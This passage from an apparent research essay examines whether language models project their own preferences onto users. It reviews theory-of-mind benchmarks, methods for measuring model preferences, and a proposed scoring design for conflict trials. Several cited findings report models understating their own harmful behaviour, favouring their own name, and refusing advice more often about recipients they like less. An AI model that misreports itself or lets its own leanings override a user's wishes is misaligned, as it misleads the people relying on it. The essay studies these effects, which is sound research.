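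The table shows the percentage of correct answers from 20 graduate students, who answered in Chinese, from the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and from all ten models on average. (The averages follow from the individual scores in the paper.)

| Ability | Questions | Students | GPT-4, Chinese / English | Ten models, Chinese / English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple desires | 20 | 100 | 100 / 90 | 68.5 / 72 |
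| Influence of desires on actions and emotions | 100 | 71.7 | 58.1 / 50.6 | 50.4 / 49.2 |
| Actions that contradict desires | 40 | 77.5 | 75 / 70 | 61 / 59.8 |
| Discrepant desires | 20 | 70 | 70 / 40 | 45.5 / 37 |

The models did worst on discrepant desires, the ability that the broccoli task tests. But only 20 of the 2,860 questions cover this ability, so each question counts for five percentage points. GPT-4 got 14 right in Chinese and eight in English, although the questions were the same. A score of 14 is compatible with a true rate from about 48 to 85 per cent, and a score of eight with one from about 22 to 61 per cent. The differences between models on this ability therefore mean very little.

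The students did no better than GPT-4 did in Chinese, and the published example suggests why. Li Hua, who loves outdoor adventures, invites Wang Fang, a quiet librarian who likes to read on weekends, to go out for the weekend. The students had to choose where Li Hua plans to take her from four options: hiking, the library, a sports park and skiing. Hiking suits Li Hua's taste, but a thoughtful friend might choose the library, so someone could give either answer while understanding that the two want different things. Chen and colleagues agreed on all 20 answers, but they had up to two rounds of discussion, while the students got no extra instructions or examples.

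The boundaries between the four abilities are also loose. In another story, a girl wants to go to an amusement park, her father thinks it will be too noisy, and the reader has to choose the best way to persuade him. *ToMBench* files this under the influence of desires on actions and emotions, while a later benchmark, *CogToM*, files nearly the same story under discrepant desires. The reader has to judge which argument would work on the father, so a model that notices he disagrees may still fail because it is bad at persuasion.

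Chen and colleagues also had the models reason step by step before answering. The average score on the 20 discrepant-desire questions barely changed, at 46.5 per cent in Chinese and 35.5 per cent in English, but GPT-4's English score rose from eight correct answers to 13.

### From a high chair to a paragraph

Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *CogToM*, stayed much closer to the original experiment. Their "yummy-yucky task" puts the reader into the story. In the published example, you are sitting in a room with Ayaka, who tastes the food in front of you. She eats a carrot with a look of disgust, broccoli with a happy expression ("It's delicious!") and a cookie with a pained one. She then reaches out her hand and asks for a little more. You are then told, "You really enjoy eating cookies, but dislike eating broccoli and carrots," and asked which food you would hand her. The options are broccoli,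 cookies, carrot and orange, and the right answer is broccoli.

Each part of the toddlers' task has a counterpart in the story, but something changes every time.

| Broccoli task | Story | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| The child tries both foods, and coders judge which it prefers | A sentence says what "you" like | Nobody measures a preference |
| The adult shows pleasure or disgust | The text names her feelings and quotes her opinion | The model has no face to interpret |
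| The adult holds her hand midway between two bowls | The model sees four lettered options | Guessing succeeds 25 per cent of the time instead of 50 |
| The child can give her nothing | The model has to pick a letter | Hesitation leaves no trace |
| Some children meet an adult who shares their taste | Ayaka's taste always differs from "yours" | There are no matching trials |

Describing the adult's facial expressions in words removes most of the inference. The toddlers had to work out from her reactions which food she would want more of, whereas a model can pick the food named just before the word "delicious". This makes the story more like the easy question about Mr Jones, in which the experimenter names his favourite snack.

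Forcing a model to answer also removes the evidence that a non-response can provide. Some of the 14-month-olds who gave the adult nothing may have noticed a difference in taste but not known how to deal with it. A model that is undecided in some comparable way still has to produce a letter, which is scored as right or wrong.

Without matching trials, a model can also do fairly well for the wrong reason. In Ayaka's story, "you" dislike two foods. A model that ignored Ayaka and picked one of these at random would be right half the time.

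Each toddler had only one trial, but a model can answer more than a hundred of these story questions, enough to draw some conclusions about that particular model. The additional answer options also make mistakes more informative. A model that answers "cookies" may have relied on what "you" like, one that answers "carrot" has picked a food that nobody in the story likes, and one that answers "orange" has guessed at a food Ayaka has not tasted. However, Tong and colleagues report only how often the models were right, not which wrong answers they gave.

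Both teams acknowledge that answering questions about a story differs from interacting with a person. Chen and colleagues warn that a model may understand the principles of theory of mind and still not apply them when it talks to people. Tong and colleagues note that their scenes are static, while in a real interaction people keep revising what they think about each other.

### How CogToM works

*CogToM* contains 46 tasks and 8,513 questions, in Chinese and English. Tong and colleagues compare its coverage with 11 earlier benchmarks. Nine of these include questions about someone who is wrong about where an object is, but only two, *ToMBench* and *NegotiationToM*, cover discrepant desires. *ToMBench* is the only one of the 11 that covers all four desire abilities, as *CogToM* does.

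For most tasks, the researchers wrote a few examples and had GPT-5.1, one of the tested models, write many more. Two trained graduate students then answered each question independently and flagged any that seemed faulty, and an expert settled the disagreements. For the persuasion stories, the expert found a fault in the question or in GPT-5.1's proposed answer in 17 per cent of cases. The two students agreed on all 112 yummy-yucky questions and flagged no faults, so a model's failure on these can't be attributed to their wording, as it could be for the question about Li Hua's weekend.

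The 22 models range from the Llama 2 series, released in July 2023, to GPT-5.1 and others from late 2025. Each model answered every question five times, with the options in a different order each time. Four of the orders are rotations that put the right answer in each position once, and the fifth is a random shuffle. A model's score is its average over the five attempts, so a model that always chose the first option would score about 25 per cent, the same as one that guessed.

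The models had to reply with only a letter, without explanation or reasoning. This seems fair for the yummy-yucky task, since most adults would know at once what to hand Ayaka. It is much less fair for tasks that take several steps. In one, you see a picture of the sun on one side of a die and have to say which picture someone standing opposite you sees. You need to recall which number the sun stands for, subtract it from seven and find the picture for the result.

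On the two tasks that involve seeing things from another position, the models' median accuracy was only about 20 per cent. Tong and colleagues attribute this to difficulty separating one's own view from other people's, which would matter a great deal for projection. But the low scores are weak evidence that models confuse themselves with others, because the models also had to solve a spatial puzzle without writing anything down, and some questions are about two other people, with no "you" involved.

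### What the models got wrong

Across all the tasks, the Llama 2 models scored between 45 and 55 per cent, while the best models, such as GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, scored above 80. The models generally did well on desires, averaging about 95 per cent on the multiple-desires task. In the example for that task, a boy finds money and starts thinking about how to spend it, then stops to help his aunt pick apples. The correct answer is that he will go to the shop afterwards.

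The average score on the yummy-yucky task was about 60 per cent. Mixtral-8x7B scored about 65 per cent, compared with nearly 100 per cent on the multiple desires task. Llama-2-7B scored below 20 per cent and Qwen-7B-Chat scored 5 per cent.

The model only has to remember what the boy wants to follow his story, but to help Ayaka it has to keep her tastes separate from "yours", and one of the wrong options is a food the text has just described favourably. These differences could explain much of the gap between the two tasks.

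Qwen-7B-Chat scored 5 per cent, whereas guessing would have scored about 25, so something must have drawn it towards the wrong answers. Trouble with the answer format can't be the main reason, because the model scored 71 per cent on another task with the same format. It was most likely drawn to the food that "you" enjoy, which appears in the question immediately before the request for a choice. If so, the model made the same mistake as seven of the eight 14-month-olds, who gave the adult crackers she disliked.

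Even then, the cause need not be the same. The model may have attributed "your" taste to Ayaka, or it may have repeated the last food that came with a positive word. To separate these explanations, the story could say that a third character, Ben, enjoys cookies, with no mention of what "you" like. If the model still gives Ayaka the cookies, its mistake doesn't come from attributing "your" taste to her. Moving the sentence about cookies to the beginning of the story would show whether the order matters. Tong and colleagues report neither check.

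Tong and colleagues compared the models with children by arranging six tasks in the order in which children master them, from the yummy-yucky task to recognising hidden emotions. Children find the early tasks easier, but a considerable share of the models showed the opposite pattern, which the researchers call a "developmental inversion". Qwen-7B-Chat showed it most clearly, scoring 5, 28, 52, 40, 68 and 71 per cent on the six tasks in order. The researchers take the pattern as a sign that models learn to simulate theory of mind from text instead of developing it as children do.

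### Old models or new ones?

The three models that Tong and colleagues single out for low scores on the yummy-yucky task all date from 2023. For the strongest recent models, they describe a dip on a different task, "see-know", which tests understanding of how what people have seen affects what they know and do. GPT-5.1 scored 62 per cent on this task and 96 per cent on hidden emotions. This is also an inversion, but it concerns knowledge and doesn't show whether GPT-5.1 can tell one person's desires from another's.

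Some indirect evidence suggests that it can. When GPT-5.1 wrote the yummy-yucky questions, it also had to supply the answers, and both annotators agreed with all of them. But this is easier than answering someone else's question, because the writer of a story can decide on the answer first.

The average of 60 per cent does not show how well the newer models did, because it includes twelve models, out of 22, that are small or date from 2023 or earlier. If the other ten had answered every question correctly, these twelve would have averaged about 27 per cent, which is close to guessing. That is possible, given how badly Qwen-7B-Chat and Llama-2-7B did, but Mixtral's 65 per cent makes it less likely. If the twelve averaged 45 per cent, the other ten, which are larger and mostly newer, would have averaged 78. Small or older models therefore account for a good part of the low average, though perhaps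 not all of it.

Tong and colleagues released the code and questions when they published the benchmark at a conference in July 2026, so anyone can run the task on newer models. Recording which wrong option each model picks would be useful, as would a second run that lets the models reason first. If a model picked the cookies only when it had to answer immediately, it would have the information it needs but fail to use it without reasoning first.

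### The model's own preference is never at stake

Even a perfect score on these stories would not show whether an assistant represents others' preferences as distinct from its own. In the weekend story, for example, Li Hua likes hiking and Wang Fang likes the library. The model can infer what each of them wants without using its own preferences.

The same is true of the largest desire task in *CogToM*, which has 490 questions about pairs of people who disagree. In the example, the twins Luna and Lluvia are choosing their birthday dinner. Luna wants hotpot and Lluvia wants steamed fish. The model has to say where each twin would take the family if the choice were hers, and how each would feel about going to either restaurant. This is a good test of whether a model can keep two people's desires apart, because naming the same restaurant for both twins would make one answer wrong. But it can't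 detect projection, since nobody has established which dinner the model would choose.

The yummy-yucky task addresses the model as "you", but this does not solve the problem, because the "you" who enjoys cookies is a role that lasts for one question. The same prompt begins by telling the model that it is a helpful assistant, and the next question may give it different tastes. A toddler who likes crackers has that preference before the task begins. In the story, "your" preference is stated in the text, just like Ayaka's, and the model only has to keep track of which preference belongs to whom.

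An assistant's own leanings come from its training, not from a sentence in the prompt. A model that tends to write plainly could read that "you" like plain prose and a retired engineer likes ornate prose. It could then correctly choose the ornate description for her from four options, but still write three plain sentences when she asks it for a description.

Story items never involve the model's own preferences, although models have some that a test could use. For example, Wang and colleagues found in experiments on 20 models that models favour tasks whose ideal answers resemble what they write when left to write freely.

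One argument for assigned preferences is that the researcher can control them more precisely than a model's trained preferences. As it stands, Ayaka's story can't separate projection from the popular default, because cookies are both what "you" like and what most people would probably choose. But the researcher can rewrite it so that "you" love broccoli, Ayaka loves carrots and neither of you likes cookies. Answering "broccoli" would then suggest that the model is projecting the assigned preference, "cookies" that it is falling back on the popular default, and "carrots" that it understands what Ayaka wants.

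Stories can test whether a model keeps track of who wants what. A model that can't do this even when the text states both preferences will probably struggle with real users too. Success doesn't rule out that the model may project its own preferences onto others, because the stories never put its trained preferences in competition with anyone else's. To create that competition, a researcher would first have to let the model choose for itself and record what it picks, as Repacholi and Gopnik did with their two bowls.

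## Finding out what the model itself prefers

When Repacholi and Gopnik watched children eat, a few did not prefer the crackers. If a child liked broccoli best, offering broccoli to an adult who also liked it would not show that the child could set aside their own preference.

A tester who only guesses what a model prefers can mistake matching trials for conflict trials. If the guess is wrong for a share *w* of the items, a model that always projects its own preference will answer correctly on a share *w* of the supposed conflict trials. With *w* at 0.3, it scores 30 per cent, the same as a model that follows the evidence 30 per cent of the time on correctly labelled trials. If nobody has measured the model's preferences, *w* is unknown, and the tester cannot tell from the score whether the model is projecting.

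### Repeating the choice

In place of the two bowls, the tester gives the model a forced choice between two options, such as a plain and an ornate description of the same hotel, and asks which it would pick for itself. One answer is not enough, because it may depend on chance, the wording of the question or which option came first.

The order of the options strongly affects some models' choices. Wang and colleagues estimated how much each of 20 models favoured an option for its position alone. In their experiment with questions from Quora, six models were biased enough that they would pick the option in the favoured position at least 76 per cent of the time when they liked both equally. The tester therefore has to show every pair in both orders.

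Wording and earlier answers can also sway the choice. Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote ten paraphrases of each general question in *Alignment Revisited*. They also recommend a new session for every prompt, because a model that can see its earlier answer tends to stay consistent with it. A model set to give its most likely answer each time will mostly repeat itself, so the tester learns more from changing the wording and the order than from asking the same question again.

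Suppose a tester is screening two items, using invented numbers for illustration. The tester writes four versions of each question, shows each version with the options in both orders, and runs each combination in five separate sessions, which gives 40 choices per item. The tester admits an item only if the model picks the same option at least 80 per cent of the time in each order and more than half the time in every wording.

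| Item | Picks when listed first | Picks when listed second | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain description, against ornate | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 36 of 40 | Admit, if all four wordings agree |
| Friendly description, against formal | 18 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 22 of 40 | Drop |

A tester who always listed the friendly description first would have recorded a 90 per cent preference for it, mostly because of position bias. Log-odds can separate the model's liking for a description from its position bias. They are the logarithm of the chance of picking an option divided by the chance of not picking it. If *d* is the model's liking for the option and *p* is its bias towards the first position, the log-odds are *d* + *p* when the option comes first and *d* − *p* when it comes second. For the friendly description these are 2.20 and −1.39, so *d* is 0.41 and *p* is 1.79. Without position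 bias, the model would pick the friendly description only about 60 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives about 91 per cent for the plain description. Wang and colleagues' statistical model makes a similar correction across all pairs at once.

The threshold of 80 per cent is a judgement, but its effects can be calculated. If the model is indifferent and has no position bias, an item passes about once in 14,000 attempts. If the model's true rate of picking one option is 70 per cent, the item passes about 6 per cent of the time, and at 90 per cent it passes about 92 per cent of the time. A strict threshold is useful because projecting a weak preference looks much like guessing. A model that always projected a 90 per cent preference would get only about 10 per cent of conflict trials right, whereas one that projected a 55 per cent preference would get about 45 per cent right.

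Some researchers exclude whole models as well. In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) measured how willing 54 models were to take or recommend risks. They asked most questions ten times, and for questions about lotteries they reversed the options in half the repetitions. They dropped models that failed a test of basic economic reasoning or whose answers varied too much, which left 29. They note that no standard cutoff exists and that theirs were lenient. More capable models tended to have more consistent preferences, so more items should pass as models improve.

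### Letting the model say that it has no preference

A forced choice makes an indifferent model appear to have a preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) also let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". When asked which of two abstract values, such as truthfulness and privacy, mattered more, the models gave one of these neutral answers between 48 and 100 per cent of the time.

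The researchers compared each model's ranking of 16 values with the ranking implied by its forced choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. When the largest Llama 3.1 model could decline to rank a pair of values, the correlation between the two rankings rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Removing these neutral answers made the remaining ones more informative. But when models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because too few firm choices remained.

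A tester could add a round of questions that offers a neutral answer and drop any item for which the model often chooses that answer. This will remove many items about values, including some that the model would have decided one way in practice.

### Saying, choosing and doing

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. Gu and colleagues applied this distinction to language models in 2025. They asked each model 23 general questions, then asked it to choose in specific situations. One general question was whether people put physical attractiveness above financial success when choosing a partner. In one of the situations that followed, the model played Peter, who had to choose between a very attractive woman and one who earns more.

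For each question, the researchers compared how often the model endorsed a principle in general with how often it followed that principle in the situations. The average gap was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A model that endorsed a principle in 90 per cent of the paraphrases and followed it in 53 per cent of the situations would have a gap of 0.37. On one question about risk, the gap was 1 for GPT-4.1, a complete reversal, and 0.14 for Gemini.

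The gaps show that a model's general statements predict its particular choices poorly, but not every gap is an inconsistency in the model's own preferences. The question about attractiveness is about what people do, while the choice that follows is Peter's, so a model could truthfully say that most people value looks and still have Peter choose the higher earner. Wang and colleagues also object that the situations were hypothetical and the models had no reason to think they were making a real choice.

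Wang and colleagues therefore made the models carry out whatever they chose. In one experiment, a model picked between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures. Models might pick the shorter version just because they favour short outputs, so the researchers compared tedious tasks with creative ones at the same length. The models usually chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious. The hotel descriptions need a similar control, because if the plain one is also shorter, the tester can't tell whether the model prefers plainness or brevity.

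It is unclear whether work burdens a model the way losing money burdens a person. Still, making the model act on its choice lets the tester check whether its behaviour fits its answer. If a model picks the plain description but writes ornate ones when nobody specifies a style, the item is not safe to use.

Such mismatches are likely, at least in small models. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, inferred models' values from short decisions about everyday dilemmas and from the order of arguments in long answers. In five families of small models, the two sets of values were only weakly correlated. A preference measured with multiple-choice questions may therefore not hold in a test where the model writes at length.

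Asking a model to describe itself is even less reliable. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions about their own behaviour with their predictions about a generic agent. It reports that on six tests of harmful behaviour, models predicted lower rates for themselves than for the generic agent, by about 0.15 when they answered in general terms. The predictions about the generic agent matched the models' actual behaviour at least as well.

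### When a preference predicts what the model does later

A preference that never affects a model's behaviour towards users could not cause much projection. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether preferences predict behaviour in five unnamed leading models. They measured each model's preferences among 72 possible donation recipients by asking about all 2,556 pairs, five times each and in both orders. For half of the recipients, they also asked for a complete ranking. The two methods agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

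In separate sessions, a simulated user asked which of two recipients to donate to. The models' advice closely followed their own preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Models also refused more often to give advice when it involved recipients they liked less. But when a correct answer would earn money for a recipient, preferences had little effect on accuracy. On a reading test, two models did better for recipients they preferred, by less than one percentage point, one tended to do worse for them, and two showed no clear relation. On longer tasks with tools, the researchers found no effect, though they ran too few trials to detect a small one.

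*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether a model does better when success brings about an outcome it prefers. Wang and colleagues reported no reliable effect. A test of projection should therefore look at advice and recommendations, where preferences matter most, rather than at how hard a model works.

The donation result is not yet evidence of projection, because the simulated users had given no sign of what they wanted. A model may also prefer a charity because it judges the charity more effective, in which case recommending it is good advice. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences.

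Fish and colleagues came closer to comparing the model's influence with the user's. They gave models a standard questionnaire about risky activities, then asked them to respond to dilemmas that people had written about their own lives. Those people had filled in the same questionnaire. A model's own score predicted how often it recommended the riskier course, with an estimated difference of about 6.5 percentage points between the most cautious and most daring of the 29 models. The effect of the writer's score was not distinguishable from zero.

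This does not show that the model's preference matters more than the user's, because the two estimates, 0.051 and 0.032, are close and each has a standard error above 0.02. The models also never saw the authors' scores, and a dilemma about changing careers may reveal little about its author's taste for risk.

### Choosing for oneself and predicting someone else

A model's own preference can differ from its prediction of what a typical person would choose, so asking for the prediction is not a reliable way to find the preference. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) found this difference in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*. They gave eight models a task in which the player divides points between themselves and another person. In one prompt, they told the model that it was a participant and should make the choice it most preferred. In the other,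 they told it to predict what a participant would prefer.

On average, the models were more generous when predicting someone else's choice. Most shifted only a little, but GPT-5.4 went from self-interested to generous when the options were in their usual order. Reversing the order also changed the models' answers, and it made GPT-5.4's more generous. A tester who changed the order and the question at once could not tell which had caused the shift.

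The first prompt also cast the model as a participant in an experiment, so its answers may predict how a participant would behave. To learn what the assistant prefers, the tester should let the model answer as the assistant. Even then, a different answer to a question about other people does not prove that the model represents their preferences separately from its own, because the change in wording alone may have changed its choice.

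### Is it only playing a role?

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) shows that a model's apparent preference can depend on how it is accessed. The researchers asked models to write one of two AI systems' names next to each word in a list of good and bad words. On its public website, GPT-4o favoured its own name 90 per cent of the time against Claude and 98 per cent against Gemini. Through the API, the preference disappeared, with rates of 51 and 53 per cent.

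The researchers suspected that this version lacked information about which model it was. When they added a line saying that it was ChatGPT, the preference returned. When they told it that it was one of its rivals, it favoured its real name less than 1 per cent of the time, so the preference followed the identity the model had been given.

Lehr and colleagues doubt that this is role-play. They reasoned that a model playing a part to please the user should become neutral when told to be neutral and unbiased, but Gemini's bias did not change. This is weak evidence, because models don't always follow such instructions. When Mahajan and colleagues put models' own stated values into the models' instructions, the models' choices often fitted those values no better than before, and sometimes worse. A preference that switches to a competitor after one line of text also looks very much like role-play.

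The objection applies to other preferences too. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) points out that the preferences a model displays may belong to the persona it has adopted, which is a helpful assistant by default, and that other personas can have radically different preferences. On this view, the assistant's preference for plain prose is only a habit of a trained character, and the model has no self whose preferences it could project onto others.

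A test of projection depends less than it might seem on whether the model has a taste of its own or only a trained default, because the engineer who wants an ornate description gets a plain one either way. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about delegation: when instructions are incomplete and the model answers directly, the preference that matters is the one it has before it reasons. The researchers also trained chosen levels of risk aversion into a model and recovered them accurately from its choices in new situations, so a preference can come entirely from training and still be stable enough to measure.

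This reply works only if the default stays the same throughout the test. The tester therefore has to use the same system prompt (the standing instructions that tell a model who it is and how to behave) when measuring the model's preferences and in the later trials. Lehr and colleagues' experiment also shows that a preference found on a public website may be missing when a researcher accesses the same model in another way.

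A harder problem is that a model may keep picking an option for reasons unrelated to preference. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025) mentions a study in which reasoning models preferred music artists with numbers in their names. Such a quirk could pass every check described so far. If the model then picked the same artists for a user, it might seem to be projecting its own taste when it was only favoring names with numbers. A simple check would be to ask the model which option it would rather avoid. A model with a real preference should name the other option, while one responding only to the name may pick the same option again.

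### Which preferences to test

Answer style suits the test best. The tester can ask the model to choose between descriptions of two styles, then have it write an answer and check whether the answer matches its choice. Users also prefer different styles for reasons unrelated to who is right.

Asking a model to choose between tasks also works well, because it can do the task it picks and its preferences are often strong. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with questions from Quora, models typically chose their favourite category over their least favourite about 97 per cent of the time. They liked explaining concepts and avoided ethical judgements and product recommendations. But a user's wish to have a task done is different from a wish to do it, so the experimenter has to make clear which one the question is about.

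Testers can use a model's risk preferences if they measure them in the same setting as the later trials. Fish and colleagues found that the questionnaire predicted advice but choices between lotteries did not. With small stakes, models often just calculated the average payouts and picked the higher one. Larger stakes revealed differences between models, but the choices still did not predict advice. Claude Opus 5, for instance, was fairly willing to go whitewater rafting but advised taking a guaranteed $30,000 over a 1 per cent chance of $10 million.

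Values are harder to determine because models so often respond that the answer depends on the situation. The tester would have to use specific dilemmas and accept that many of them will fail the threshold.

Tastes that the model cannot have, such as a liking for broccoli, are the least suitable. A model may consistently answer "crackers", but it never eats, so no behaviour can confirm the answer, which may just repeat what most people like. Questions about impossible activities can still be informative as part of a larger measure. Asked about taking a skydiving class, Grok 4.20 rated itself 6 out of 7, while GPT-5.6 Terra said that it had no personal preferences and gave a hypothetical 3. In a separate experiment, people were about four times as likely to rate Grok's advice riskier than GPT-5.6 Terra's as the reverse. The skydiving answers fit this difference in advice, and a test could use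 that difference rather than a taste for skydiving.

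## Designing and scoring trials in which model and user want different things

Once a tester knows which options a model reliably picks for itself, the tester can rebuild the broccoli task around them. The full test is a proposal, though researchers have run most of its parts. Wang and colleagues and others have measured what models prefer, and several groups have tested how well models infer a user's taste. Apparently nobody has combined the two in a trial where the user's preference conflicts with a measured preference of the model.

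### A trial from start to finish

Suppose a model reliably picks plain prose for itself, and the tester wants to know what it will choose for a retired engineer who likes ornate prose. The tester prepares three equally long descriptions of the same hotel: one plain, one ornate and one full of jokes. Neither the model nor the engineer favours the jokey description.

The model then reads an earlier conversation in which the user reacts to three descriptions of a garden. In a conflict trial, the user is the engineer, who is delighted with the ornate description and sends back the other two. In a matching trial, a different user is delighted with the plain one and sends back the other two just as firmly. Neither user names a style, because if they did, a model could find the answer by looking for the same word.

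Next, the tester asks the model which hotel description the user would like best, or asks it to write one for her. When the model chooses between descriptions, the tester puts each style in each position equally often. At the end of the conversation, the tester asks again which description the model would pick for itself, to check whether it has started mirroring the user's preference.

Each trial has to include enough evidence to establish what the user wants, without making it so obvious that every model gets every trial right. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) found that the newest shopping agents of the time made almost no mistakes when the prompt named a colour, a brand or a budget. A test with instructions that explicit could not detect a weak bias towards the model's own favourite.

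The third option should also suit the user as badly as the model's favourite does. Otherwise, errors towards the favourite may have a cause other than the model's own preference. A flight recommendation experiment by Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, shows why. The simulated users cared to different degrees about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the user preferred. The researchers compared its recommendations with those of an ideal assistant that drew the best possible conclusions from the same choices.

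A small Gemma model trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations agreed with that assistant 84 per cent of the time. The same model trained on the users' true choices agreed with it 69 per cent of the time, and the original model did little better than guessing. When the first model was wrong, it gave the ideal assistant's second choice an average probability of 52 per cent and the last choice only 17 per cent. So when a model that reasons well makes a mistake, it tends to favour the second-best option. If the engineer finds plain prose tolerable and jokes unbearable, a model may choose plain prose for her by mistake without projecting its own preference onto her.

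One safeguard is to swap the roles of ornate prose and jokes across users, so that each is the preferred style for some users and the third option for others. Any general appeal of either style then tends to cancel out.

### Where the errors go

Suppose the model answers 194 of 200 matching trials and 158 of 200 conflict trials correctly. In its 42 errors on conflict trials, it picks its own favourite 36 times and the third option six times. The tester can calculate two scores from these results.

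| Score | Calculation | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | 97% − 79% | 18 points | How much worse the model does when the user's taste differs from its own, for whatever reason |
| Excess towards the favourite | 18% − 3% | 15 points | How much more often the model wrongly picks its own favourite than the other wrong option |

If the model's own preference had no effect, the 42 errors should split about evenly between the two wrong options. The model chose the third option six times, which suggests that about six of its 36 choices of its own favourite were also ordinary slips. That leaves 30, or 15 per cent of the trials. The accuracy gap is three points larger because the model also made more ordinary slips on conflict trials than on matching ones, about 12 compared with six.

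Another model could have the same 18-point gap but make 21 errors in each direction, so its excess would be zero. The conflict trials would still be harder for this model, perhaps because users who like ornate prose give less clear feedback, but there would be no evidence that its own taste was the cause.

With 200 trials of each kind, both scores have a margin of error of about six points either way if the trials are independent. If the tester creates the 200 trials by rewording 20 items ten times each, the margin may be much wider, because a model that fails one version of an item will often fail the others.

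Researchers testing whether models can tell what someone else sees have already counted how often wrong answers match the model's own view. In *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed 103 models a card marked with characters such as "81" and a toy monkey facing it from the other side. The models had to choose what the monkey sees from four options: the rotated string (the right answer), the string as the camera shows it, a string that resembles the right answer and an unrelated one. They chose the right answer 9 per cent of the time, the camera's view 76 per cent and the unrelated string 5 per cent.

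Even such a large excess does not show that the models confused the monkey's view with their own. In a control experiment with 24 of the models, they recognised 90 per cent of the time that the monkey sees something different. But when they had to rotate the string with no monkey involved, they were right 26 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. Many may have known that "81" was wrong for the monkey but answered "81" anyway because they could not work out the right answer.

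The same could happen with preferences, so the tester should also ask the model, in a separate session, what the conversation shows about the engineer's taste. If the model can't tell, it may have chosen plain prose as a fallback.

### When it is reasonable to rely on a prior

A fallback can be reasonable. Suppose a toddler or a model has good reason to think that 70 per cent of people prefer crackers to broccoli. This is its prior, the probability it assigns before seeing how a particular person reacts. The person then smiles at the broccoli. If 45 per cent of broccoli lovers would smile like that but only 5 per cent of cracker lovers, the smile favours broccoli by 9 to 1.

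Bayes' rule combines the two by multiplying each prior probability by the strength of the evidence for that option and then rescaling so that the results add up to 1. The probability that this person prefers broccoli is

(0.3 × 9) / (0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 1) = 2.7 / 3.4 ≈ 0.79.

If the smile is ambiguous and favours broccoli only 2 to 1, the probability of broccoli is 0.6 / 1.3, or about 0.46, so someone who has to hand over one food should still choose the crackers. The evidence has to favour broccoli by more than 7 to 3 to outweigh this prior.

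A tester who used the ambiguous smile in a conflict trial would therefore mark a sensible answer as an error and might mistake it for projection. The more unusual the user's taste, the stronger the evidence has to be. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates that 46 per cent of users dislike emoji, but that only 9 per cent prefer shorter responses when other features stay the same. A likelihood ratio of about 1.2 to 1 is therefore enough to conclude that a user probably dislikes emoji, while it takes about 10 to 1 to conclude that a user probably prefers shorter responses. This makes emoji more suitable than length for conflict trials. Tables are also more suitable, since 42 per cent of users prefer a response without one.

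Children's answers also depend on how strong the evidence is. In an experiment that *The Child as Econometrician* describes, a squirrel puppet took five red discs from a box, and children of three and four had to pick the toy it liked from a red disc, a blue flower and a yellow cylinder. They picked the disc 48 per cent of the time when the box had held only discs, 65 per cent when half of the toys were discs and 84 per cent when only 18 per cent were. In Ma and Xu's experiment, where the evidence went against the child's own taste, 16-month-olds offered an adult a boring toy in 9 per cent of cases when she had had nothing else to choose from, and in 44 per cent when she had picked it six times from among more numerous exciting toys.

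A test for models should likewise vary the evidence of what the user wants, from none to overwhelming. A model that only relies on a reasonable prior will stop choosing its own favourite for the user once the evidence is strong enough, while a model that projects its preferences despite the evidence will keep choosing it.

The trials without evidence measure the model's prior. Suppose a model gives broccoli a probability of 50 per cent after seeing evidence that favours it 9 to 1. If the model gave crackers 70 per cent beforehand, it has treated the evidence as if it were only 7 to 3. If it gave crackers 90 per cent beforehand, then 50 per cent is what Bayes' rule requires, and any fault lies in the prior. Some models let researchers read the probability of each answer directly, as Saponara and colleagues did with eight of them. Counting repeated answers works less well, because a model that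 always picks the likelier option will switch from crackers to broccoli at a single point.

None of this shows where the prior came from. A model may start from 70 per cent for crackers because its training data included a lot about what people eat, or because it treats its own answer as typical. To distinguish these explanations, the tester has to compare options that differ both in popularity and in how strongly the model prefers them.

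### Separating the influences on a choice

Evidence, the model's own preference, popularity and position can all affect the same answer. A regression can estimate how much each contributes, as long as they vary independently of one another. Each option gets a score

*U* = *aE* + *bS* + *cP* + *dL*.

In the simplest version, *E* is 1 for the option the user's reactions favour and 0 for the others. *S* is 1 for the model's own favourite, and *L* is 1 for the option listed first. *P* is the logarithm of the share of people who would choose the option. The model picks each option with probability exp(*U*) divided by the sum of exp(*U*) over all three options. The coefficient *b* is the one that matters for projection.

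In the invented results, the model chose the engineer's style 158 times, its own favourite 36 times and the third option six times. If we ignore popularity and position, *a* is the logarithm of 158/6, or 3.27, and *b* is the logarithm of 36/6, or 1.79. Being the model's favourite therefore makes an option six times as likely to be chosen as the third option. On matching trials, where both influences favour the same style, these values predict 98.75 per cent correct answers, close to the 97 per cent in the example.

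But if plain prose was also the most popular style in every trial, 1.79 combines the effects of *b* and *c*, and no calculation can separate them.

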